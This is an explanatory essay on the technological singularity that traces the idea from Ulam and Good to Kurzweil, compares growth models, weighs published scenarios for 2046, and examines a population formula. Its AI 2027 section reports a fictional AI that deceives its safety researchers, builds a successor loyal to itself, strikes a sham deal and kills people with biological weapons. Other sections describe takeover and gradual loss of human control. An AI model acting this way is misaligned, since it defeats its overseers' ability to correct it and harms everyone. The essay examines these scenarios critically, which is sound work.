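# The technological singularity and how far human life could change within one generation

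## What the claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life in ways no one can reliably predict. Most writers who expect a singularity think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. They reason that once machines do research better than people, those machines can design their own successors, and progress will then move at machine speed. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s. The boldest version of the claim is that this change will come within one generation, or about twenty years, so by roughly 2046.

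"Transform" needs a threshold, because twenty years of ordinary progress always change daily life. Smartphones changed it, but human brains still did the inventing, people aged and died much as before, and each mind stayed in one body. A transformation would have to overturn at least one fact like these for most people, not only for a few patients or billionaires. Kurzweil (2006), the American inventor whose books brought the idea to a wide public, set a similar threshold in the magazine *The Futurist*, describing change so far-reaching that "human existence on this planet will be irreversibly altered".

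### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in an obituary of John von Neumann by his fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In one sentence of the long memoir *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam didn't date the conversation. He put quotation marks round von Neumann's remark just before this sentence but not round the sentence itself, so the word may be his own. The earlier remark expressed the opposite concern, that humanity might lose its curiosity about science. Neither passage mentions thinking machines, and Ulam gave no argument that a singularity was approaching.

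*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had, and medicine would make giant strides every month. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

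Good also considered what would happen if machine intelligence had a ceiling. Computers would still transform research and trading, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though mostly without inspiration. Any explosion would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

The version that later writers quote appeared three years afterwards, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the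 last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By definition, a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines, and that step is hard to fault. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weaker. Better designers produce an explosion only if the next improvement does not become too hard to find, and only if progress is limited by design rather than by factories, money or the time that experiments take. Good's argument, as stated, assumes both. An editor had already raised the first concern in a note to his 1962 essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make progress.

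The argument also assumes that the ultraintelligent machine already exists. Good and B. V. Bowden disagreed about whether anyone would build one. Bowden had said on British television that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that for twice the price of such a machine one could probably have an ultraintelligent one. He thought it more likely than not that this would happen in the twentieth century. He described the machine as a very large artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, a description that has held up better than his date. He was sure that the machine would be worth more to the world than the economist John Maynard Keynes had been, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it could do harm instead of good.

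Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, joined Ulam's word to Good's argument. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives a short piece in *Omni* magazine of January 1983 as his first attempt in print. The influential text is Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored. It describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

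- Computers become superhumanly intelligent on their own.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology finds ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The first three routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on hardware's steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought amplifying human minds was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

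He argued by analogy that a break with the past was coming. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. The analogy is suggestive, but it covers only the part of problem-solving that happens in the head, and a new drug, for example, still has to be tested in the body before anyone knows whether it works.

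Vinge set a stricter test than Kurzweil's wording does. He called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He also thought speed alone would not bring the deepest change. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would produce any human insight.

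In notes from 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge kept his range of dates but named what he now thought was the strongest argument against the singularity, that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Under this law, each doubling of hardware effectiveness adds the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, adds only about ten times that amount. The same notes distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman control arrives within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades or perhaps more than a century. Vinge would still count a century-long takeoff as a singularity, but it would take much longer than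 one generation.

Kurzweil's 2005 book added an argument from trends and made people part of the event. *Progress at light speed*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that October, reported his date as around 2045. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes intelligent nanorobots throughout human bodies and brains, and calls this merger "just the precursor". He says the singularity proper follows when nonbiological intelligence gains access to its own design and improves itself in ever quicker cycles. He kept the date in 2024, but the publisher's summary of *The Singularity Is Nearer* defines the singularity as the link between brains and AI, with a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. A Cato Institute review still places AI that can redesign both itself and people at the core of his definition. The emphasis seems to have moved towards the merger, which makes the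 claim depend more on neuroscience than Good's version did.

### Three ideas that share the word

By the 2000s "singularity" could mean several things. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let us predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

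The second idea is *a limit to prediction*. Yudkowsky credits it to Vinge and calls it the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. On this view, minds smarter than humans will make a future that differs in kind from the present. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can work out what a smarter mind will do without being as smart.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In his strong claim, Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement set off an average of only 0.9 more, the process would die out after ten improvements in total, including the first. With an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round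 alone would produce more than a hundred.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, some forecasts might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules out such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion claim implies faster progress than they predict.

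Each idea can hold without the other two. Human engineers with ever better tools could speed up progress decade after decade, along a curve that forecasters predict correctly, without any machine ever designing its successor. Or progress could stay slow for two centuries and then produce one superhuman mind that cannot improve itself. Nobody could foresee its decisions, but there would have been no acceleration or intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion could also follow a long stagnation, set off by a single discovery, and its broad results could be predictable if the machines reliably pursued goals that people had set.

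That last possibility counts against the strong event horizon claim. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon school with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To predict its exact moves, a person would have to play at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict the moves can still confidently predict that Deep Blue will win.

So evidence for one of these ideas is not automatically evidence for the others. Fifty years of steady improvement in chips supports the idea of accelerating change but does not settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Meeting a 2046 deadline depends above all on how fast change happens, and the idea that prediction has a limit does not show that change will be fast.

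### Four kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In super-exponential growth, that percentage keeps rising. Singular growth is an extreme case of this, in which the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table starts four quantities at 100 and has each grow at 5% a year at the outset. The linear one goes on adding 5 a year, and the exponential one stays at 5%. The super-exponential rate climbs by one percentage point every year. In the singular column the rate is proportional to the size already reached: 5% at 100, 10% at 200, 20% at 400. (Growth compounds continuously.)

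| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 128 | 145 | 133 |
| 10 | 150 | 165 | 272 | 200 |
| 15 | 175 | 212 | 652 | 400 |
| 19 | 195 | 259 | 1,572 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 272 | 2,009 | no finite value |

A quantity growing towards a mathematical singularity might take ten years to double the first time, then five, then two and a half. Because each interval is half the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years. No physical quantity can grow this way, so even a model that fits past data must break down before its final date. The model doesn't show what would happen instead.

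After five years, the four quantities in the table lie between 125 and 145, so an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one for another. Even at year fifteen, the singular curve is still below the super-exponential one. Kurzweil makes a related point in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that exponential curves look straight over a short stretch, so people are tempted to expect future change to be as slow as last year's. Optimists can misread the data too, because a few years of fast growth don't establish which curve the growth is following.

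Kurzweil's own trend has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because it never becomes infinite. The summary of his essay, as first published in 2001, claims "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth", which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. His singularity is the point at which he judges that change will outrun human understanding, and no equation requires that to happen in 2045.

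### The claim in four steps

For AI to transform human life within a generation, four things have to happen:

1. AI comes to do nearly all research work, including research on AI.
2. This speeds up AI's own improvement.
3. The speed-up spreads to the rest of science and to the economy.
4. It reaches human bodies, minds and daily life.

Good covered all four steps in half a page in 1962, from the baby Newton to the monthly strides in medicine. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. AI might do nearly all research and still improve no faster than before because of a bottleneck, a part of the process that nobody can speed up and that limits the whole. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows where a bottleneck might be by separating three loops through which AI could speed up AI: better software,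 better chip technology and greater chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably take it over first. Chip production comes last because it requires new factories. Step two could be quick if software improvements alone can keep the process going, but if it needs more chips, the pace depends on how fast factories can be built.

Step three could fail if laboratories, power stations and regulators kept to their present pace while AI advanced much faster. Step four could fail if the world grew very rich but people still aged, thought and died much as they do now. Vinge's third and fourth routes could bypass the sequence, since improving the human brain directly would change how people think without AI first taking over research.

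The claim holds only if all four steps happen, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole claim about a 41% chance. At 60% per step, that falls to 13%.

All four steps also have to fit within the same twenty years. If the first took until 2040, six years would remain for the other three, including any medical treatment that has to go through trials. The steps can overlap, though. For example, AI can help find drugs long before it does nearly all research.

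## Scenarios for human life in twenty years

Progress could stall at any step between AI research and changes to human bodies and daily life, or it could continue and end badly. Writers explore these outcomes through scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold. A scenario has to be believable, but its writer need not think it the most likely future. Published scenarios for the next few decades range from a world much like today's to human extinction.

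### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

Joel Garreau, then a journalist at *The Washington Post*, interviewed inventors and scientists for his book *Radical Evolution* (2005) and sorted their expectations into three scenarios for what he called the GRIN technologies: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). *The Promise and Peril of Enhancing Our Minds, Our Bodies*, an excerpt from the book, describes the scenarios. In Heaven, something far grander replaces humanity within two generations. In Hell, humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years, or by about 2030. In Prevail, people's values and choices shape an outcome that is not settled in advance.

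The Heaven scenario is Kurzweil's vision of the future. *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (Thompson, 2007), a review by a professor of religion, highlights the claim that people will easily live to 150 and may never die, as flesh merges with machines. In this scenario, disease and poverty also disappear, more or less without anyone directing the change.

Garreau retold the scenarios in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, with a scene set fifteen years ahead. A young woman comes home from law school and tries to describe her classmates. They read books in minutes and remember everything, go a week without sleep, and can stop a wound from bleeding by concentrating on it. They call themselves the Enhanced. People who could afford the upgrades but refuse them are the Naturals, and everyone without the money or education is one of the Rest.

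The article mentions an election that YouTube had recently helped to shape, which dates it to about 2009. The fifteen years have passed, and no law school has students like these. Garreau called his scenes credible portrayals and not predictions, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows how easily a writer can make a scene believable and still get its date wrong. Even with better technology, most people would still live and think as before if only the Enhanced changed.

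The Hell scenario draws on *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote that older weapons of mass destruction were hard to get because a nuclear bomb needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programmes. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to remove those barriers, so that a small group, or one person, could do the same damage with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

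Self-replication increases the danger because an engineered virus or a tiny robot that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker has lost control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy's examples were a designed plague and "gray goo", in which artificial microbes outcompete natural ones and reduce living things to dust within days. He thought the key breakthrough behind such nanomachines was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not come by 2020. His fear of a designed plague doesn't depend on that breakthrough or on machines smarter than people, so the Hell scenario could happen long before an intelligence explosion. Joy gave no probability of his own, but he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

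Garreau devotes most of *Prevail*, his chapter on the third scenario, to Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier accepted that computer hardware was improving exponentially but denied that its effect on society followed the same curve. He measured progress by the ways people can connect with one another, from speech and writing to the telephone and the internet, and saw it rising steadily but not accelerating. He also doubted that software would ever be reliable enough to bring about the Heaven or Hell scenarios, and said seriously that a Windows crash would stop any nanorobots about to eat humanity.

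Kurzweil replied that software was improving exponentially too, with its value doubling every six years. At that rate, its value would grow about tenfold in twenty years, while the eighteen-month doubling that Garreau's book gives for information technology would multiply power about ten-thousandfold. If progress depends on the slower of the two, a generation will bring far less change than the hardware curve suggests.

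### Garreau's warning signs

Garreau listed early signs of which scenario was under way. Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*, a review of the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quotes one for Heaven and one for Hell. The sign of Heaven is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage. The phrase is now common, but sceptics use it too, so its spread is poor evidence about machines. The sign of Hell is that almost unimaginably bad things are destroying large parts of the human race or the biosphere at an accelerating pace, which would be obvious without a warning.

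The signs of Prevail are more useful, but they mix two kinds of event. Some would show people making effective choices:

- Resistance to technological change has a real effect worldwide.
- The world holds back certain technologies for altering humans, as it held back from using nuclear weapons in the second half of the twentieth century.
- Researchers abandon topics they think too dangerous, or turn down money for them.

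Others would show only that technology had fallen short of its supporters' expectations: inventions that seemed inevitable take much longer than expected, chips reach physical limits, or software fails to keep pace with hardware. A physical limit on chips would slow change whether or not anyone chose to slow it, so it can't show the human control that sets Prevail apart from the other two scenarios.

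Vinge, whom Garreau interviewed, offered a better test because it had a date and could fail. He said that anyone expecting an early singularity should be discouraged if, by 2012 or 2015, people were "still plunking around with software". In 2015 people still wrote nearly all software by hand, which by this test counted against an early singularity.

Bostrom complained that Garreau had not separated the scenarios carefully, and that it was unclear whether they were all distinct possibilities. Hell, for instance, includes both Joy's fear of extinction and the worry of Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics, that mastery over human nature could undermine human dignity. The complaint is fair, because a world in which everyone lived to 150 with a redesigned brain might be both Kurzweil's Heaven and Kass's Hell. Bostrom was not a detached reader, since the book has a chapter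 on thinkers like him who favour human enhancement.

Thompson, by contrast, thought the book too hopeful about human nature and wanted two more chapters, "Flounder" and "Limit". The Prevail scenario does assume that people who can steer technology will steer it well. None of the three scenarios covers the possibility that people keep control but use it badly.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* predicts that AI will reach human intelligence by 2029. In the early 2030s, people who take the best care of their health would reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least a year for each year that passes. During the 2030s, tiny robots would connect the outer layer of the brain to computers outside the body, so that people could do part of their thinking on machines. This would lead to the singularity in 2045, with a millionfold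 gain in intelligence.

Kurzweil's dates depend on one another. He needs AI to speed up medicine almost at once, because he puts only a few years between human-level AI and escape velocity, and new treatments normally spend longer than that in clinical trials. Escape velocity would be hard to confirm when it came, since life expectancy is an estimate of deaths that have not yet happened. Only the date for human-level AI will be easy to check soon, though people will argue about what counts as human level. A correct date for AI would not show that bodies and brains can change on this schedule, which is a question for medicine and neuroscience.

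### Two endings from one vote

*AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, covers the same early period almost month by month. In the story, a fictional American company builds AI systems that take over its programming and then its research, and progress speeds up sharply during 2027. China steals one of the models and races to catch up. Then the company's safety researchers find signs that the newest system is deceiving them and has goals of its own. A small committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits at that decision.

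In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China. The system designs its successor to be loyal to it, and the successor is so useful that leaders give it more and more authority. The successor makes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart and fills the world with robot factories. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside experts, shuts down the suspect system and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. The new systems also become superintelligent, but they obey. The United States and China reach an agreement, medicine and industry advance rapidly, and most people live comfortably without needing a job, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history. The writers said they were not recommending this ending, and they have since revised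 their dates.

The technology is the same in both endings until the vote, so faster AI progress would make the whole story more plausible without showing which ending to expect. The ending depends on whether people can detect a deceptive system and whether they would stop using it while a rival continued.

Experts disagree about whether people would keep control of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published statements about advanced AI into three camps. Two of them largely agree that superintelligence could come soon and that AI will speed up its own development. The "extinction" camp thinks humanity will lose control of it, while the "dominance" camp thinks its makers will keep control and whoever builds it first will rule. In the dominance camp's view, a small lead would grow as AI improved AI, and the leader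 could then invent weapons that cheaply neutralise everyone else's defences. A person in a dominated country might live a long and healthy life but have no say in how it is run. Amadori and colleagues add that the winning state might itself become unstable.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any deception or attack. Joy's essay includes an early version of this scenario, in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that Kurzweil had reprinted. In the passage, machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for anyone to understand, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

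Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described how economic competition could lead to the same outcome. In a completely free market, robot-run industries would compete for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what people could pay. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and using the proceeds to support everyone.

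Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues challenge that last hope in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, each institution can neglect people and still function. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and relies on machines for its security, has less reason to fear its citizens, who may then be unable to win the support Moravec had in mind. Competition keeps the process going, because a firm or country that insists on human workers falls behind.

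No single step in this scenario looks like a catastrophe, and living standards might rise for years, so it is hard to disprove in advance or to notice in time. Its weak point is the assumption that people will not use the power they still have. Voters could insist on a share of AI's profits, or on human control of courts and armies, before they lost their bargaining power. Whether they would depends on how fast the change came.

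### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the change to come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. A laboratory result has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage limits how fast the change can happen, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In the future they describe, more and more jobs consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

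They also distinguish ability from power. A system may outperform people at many tasks and still be unable to do much harm if nobody gives it the money, access and authority to act. Kulveit and his colleagues could accept this distinction and still disagree, because they expect competition to make people hand over all three. The disagreement is more about institutions than machines, so a better AI system in a laboratory would not resolve it.

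Life in 2046 could be unfamiliar even without superintelligence. The third camp that Amadori and colleagues describe, "replacement", holds that AI will take over human tasks without ending or remaking civilisation. Some of its members expect only partial automation, while others expect AI to do nearly all paid work, leaving people in the economy only as owners of capital and as consumers. In the second case, someone who owned nothing would depend entirely on other people's decisions about who gets what, even though bodies, brains and lifespans had barely changed.

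### A world that slows AI on purpose

Joy wanted to limit the dangerous technologies themselves by giving up certain lines of research, which he called relinquishment. He had rejected two alternatives, shields against rogue replicators and colonies in space. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States had concluded that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so developing them would only make the country less safe.

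Joy saw a weakness in the precedent, since biological weapons had little commercial use, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from permitted work inside ordinary businesses, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations. Kurzweil also raised a moral objection, asking whether we should tell people with cancer that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same tools.

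A more recent plan avoids part of that objection. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti (one of Amadori's co-authors) and three others, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for twenty years but let narrower AI continue, which could include AI for medicine. If such a plan worked, the singularity would not happen by 2046 because people had chosen to delay it. Like Prevail, the plan depends on human choice, but it does not depend on technology falling short of expectations. It is politically demanding, since one determined country outside the agreement could undo it.

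### The scenarios compared

Few of these writers covered every column below, so some entries follow from a scenario without appearing in it.

| Scenario | Lifespan | Work and income | Minds and bodies | Who decides | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 150 years or more | Poverty ends | Brains merge with machines by 2045 | Nobody steers | Human-level AI by about 2029, then safe brain links |
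| Hell | Cut short for most or all | The economy collapses | Little change before the disaster | Whoever misuses or mishandles the technology | Small groups gain the means of mass destruction |
| Prevail | Left open | Left open | People choose their own enhancements | Many people, from the bottom up | People learn to steer technology effectively |
| *AI 2027*, race | Ends in 2030 | A boom, then extinction | Little time to change | AI systems | AI automates AI research, and officials ignore a warning |
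| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Much longer | Comfort without jobs | Large changes become possible | A small committee | AI automates AI research, and the rebuilt systems obey |
| Gradual disempowerment | May rise, then lose protection | Wages shrink or vanish | Little change needed | Institutions that run on AI | AI becomes cheaper and better than people in most roles |
| Normal technology | Gradual gains | Jobs shift towards supervising AI | Much as now | People, firms and regulators | Adoption stays slow, and ordinary controls work |
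| Deliberate slowdown | Gradual gains | Closer to today's | Much as now | Governments, by agreement | Rival states agree and can check on one another |

People live much longer in Heaven and in the slowdown ending, but most have little say over how it happens. In scenarios where people keep a say, their bodies mostly stay the same or the writer leaves the question open. This pattern may reflect the writers' assumptions more than the likely future, since a writer who expects everything to change within a few years leaves little time for elections and treaties.

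### What a scenario can show

A careful scenario can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each event has a cause and no event rules out another. *AI 2027*, for example, describes one way a computer program could kill everyone, in enough detail for critics to dispute particular steps. A scenario can also suggest what to watch for, such as AI systems that deceive their testers or governments that get less of their revenue from taxes on wages.

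A coherent story can still be very unlikely, and readers judge this badly. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named the conjunction fallacy, asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right, because every future with both an invasion and a break is also a future with a break. The invasion made the story more convincing because it gave a reason for the break, even though adding another event that had to happen made the story less probable.

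*AI 2027* includes a stolen model, a committee vote, a sham peace deal, a biological attack and many smaller events. Their probabilities multiply, like those of the four steps in the singularity claim. If there were twenty events, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story would have only a 12% chance of coming true, even though no single event would look doubtful.

Critics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss an outcome because one story about how it happens is implausible. AI could cause human extinction by 2046 through the race ending or by some other route, so extinction must be at least as probable as the race ending. Someone who shows that the sham peace deal is far-fetched has ruled out one route but learned little about the others. Similarly, people might come to live much longer even without Kurzweil's tiny robots.

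Vague scenarios avoid the fallacy but are hard to test. Garreau wrote that Prevail does not specify a path to its outcome, so hardly any event could count against it. Vinge's remark about hand-written software could more easily be proved wrong, and it was more informative.

Garreau called it "dangerously wrong" to assign probabilities to scenarios and then ignore the unlikely ones, because the events that shock people most, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor, are the ones they had thought improbable. He is right that unlikely scenarios should not be ignored, since even a 2% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort. But a one-in-a-billion chance would justify far less, so deciding how much effort a scenario deserves requires at least a rough estimate of its probability. Pearl Harbor is also an example chosen in hindsight, and people forget the many alarming scenarios that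 never happened.

Garreau's better defence is that scenarios expose assumptions. When someone in a planning exercise says "Oh, that can't happen", he takes it as a sure sign of an unexamined assumption. He applied the test to his own three scenarios. Heaven and Hell both rest on the assumption that enough logic and evidence can reliably project human destiny, and Prevail on the assumption that a smooth curve in technology will not produce a smooth curve in human fortunes. Past growth offers a way to check the Prevail assumption, because people have lived through rapid technological change before.

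## Evidence from the long record of economic and technological growth

Many people who expect a singularity argue that growth has been speeding up for thousands of years and that, if this continues, the growth curve will turn almost vertical within a few decades. This is an outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases turned out instead of reasoning from its details, so it doesn't require a theory of how AI works. The argument depends on growth having sped up steadily in the past and still speeding up now.

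### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil applies the argument to technology in general. He argues in his law of accelerating returns that the rate of change in evolving systems, living or technological, tends to increase exponentially because each advance supplies tools for the next. He expects another technology to take over when one nears its limits.

Kurzweil's best data come from computing. The number of calculations per second that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for more than a century, even as computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Moore's law covers only chips, but the longer trend is good evidence about computers in general. It doesn't show that medicine, housing or transport are also improving exponentially.

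Kurzweil derives the law by assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to existing knowledge, and that knowledge builds up at that speed. These assumptions give exponential growth. To get faster growth, he multiplies that speed by spending on computing, which also grows exponentially. The extra speed can't last for ever, because spending that kept outgrowing the economy would eventually take up all of it.

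Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. His arithmetic is roughly right, since a century of such doublings gives between 15,000 and 20,000 years' worth, depending on whether the rate rises smoothly or in steps. But the same assumption gives only about 43 to 60 years' worth in a single generation. That would be a lot of change, roughly as much as from the 1970s to today, but not a break in human history. Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity depends much more on what he expects computers to do once they outperform brains than on this doubling rate.

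Nobody has a unit for progress in general, so Kurzweil also used lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the gaps between milestones shrink along a nearly straight line towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled milestones that Kurzweil used, became a critic of the argument. The choice of milestones can create the acceleration. If someone lists ten events from a period of 9,000 years, ten from the next 900 years and ten from the most recent 100, the average gap falls from 900 years to 90 and then to 10, whatever happened in those periods. People tend to make lists like this because they know more about recent events and find them more important. A scholar in 1500 could have made a similar list, and the curve would have pointed to a break in about 1500.

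Modis also argues that natural growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Milestones can't show which half of an S-curve we are in. A fairer test needs something people can count.

### The population formula that reaches infinity in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, counted people. The three worked at the University of Illinois, and they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three proposed that a larger human population would overcome hazards better and grow faster. They made the growth rate almost proportional to the number of people, and fitted the result to their data:

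N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is world population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bracket shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. That decimal falls in the middle of November, and they named Friday the 13th. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445 for this, but its own general equation gives 0.50.)

The table sets the formula beside the real population. The last column shows how fast the formula has population growing in that year.

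| Year | Formula | Real population | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | about 6.1 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion | 14.4% a year |

The formula did well for more than thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), one of several news stories that revived the prediction as its date approached. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* points out that the actual population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the date.

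Population growth stopped following the formula more than a decade before the total visibly departed from it. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required a rate above 2.1% from about 1980 onwards.

It failed because parents had fewer children. Population had grown so fast because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive while families stayed large. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that families then shrank as mortality fell, contraception spread and people moved to cities. The world's birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

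The formula had no term for such choices, though Von Foerster and colleagues did discuss them. They wrote that only a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for controlling population, could stop the growth, and that it would have to halve the birth rate and hold families to just over two children. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and suggested laws and heavy taxes on larger families, but most countries reached that family size without either.

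The paper gave its date a margin of only 5.5 years either way. That margin measured how closely the formula fitted past estimates, assuming the formula would continue to hold. It did not cover the possibility that people would start to behave differently, as they later did.

### From counting people to counting output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a reason why population had followed such a curve. Any number of people can use the same idea, unlike a field, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone. Before the industrial era, better ideas about farming mostly increased the population rather than making people richer. In his account, the additional people then produced more ideas, so the growth rate rose with the population.

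Kremer fitted this model to population estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The theory predicts that order, and this comparison doesn't depend on knowing exactly how many people lived in 5000 BC. But it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate, crops and the animals people could domesticate.

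More food stopped leading to more people in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. A different loop could still work, in which a richer world can pay for more research, which makes it richer again. David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tested this using gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019.

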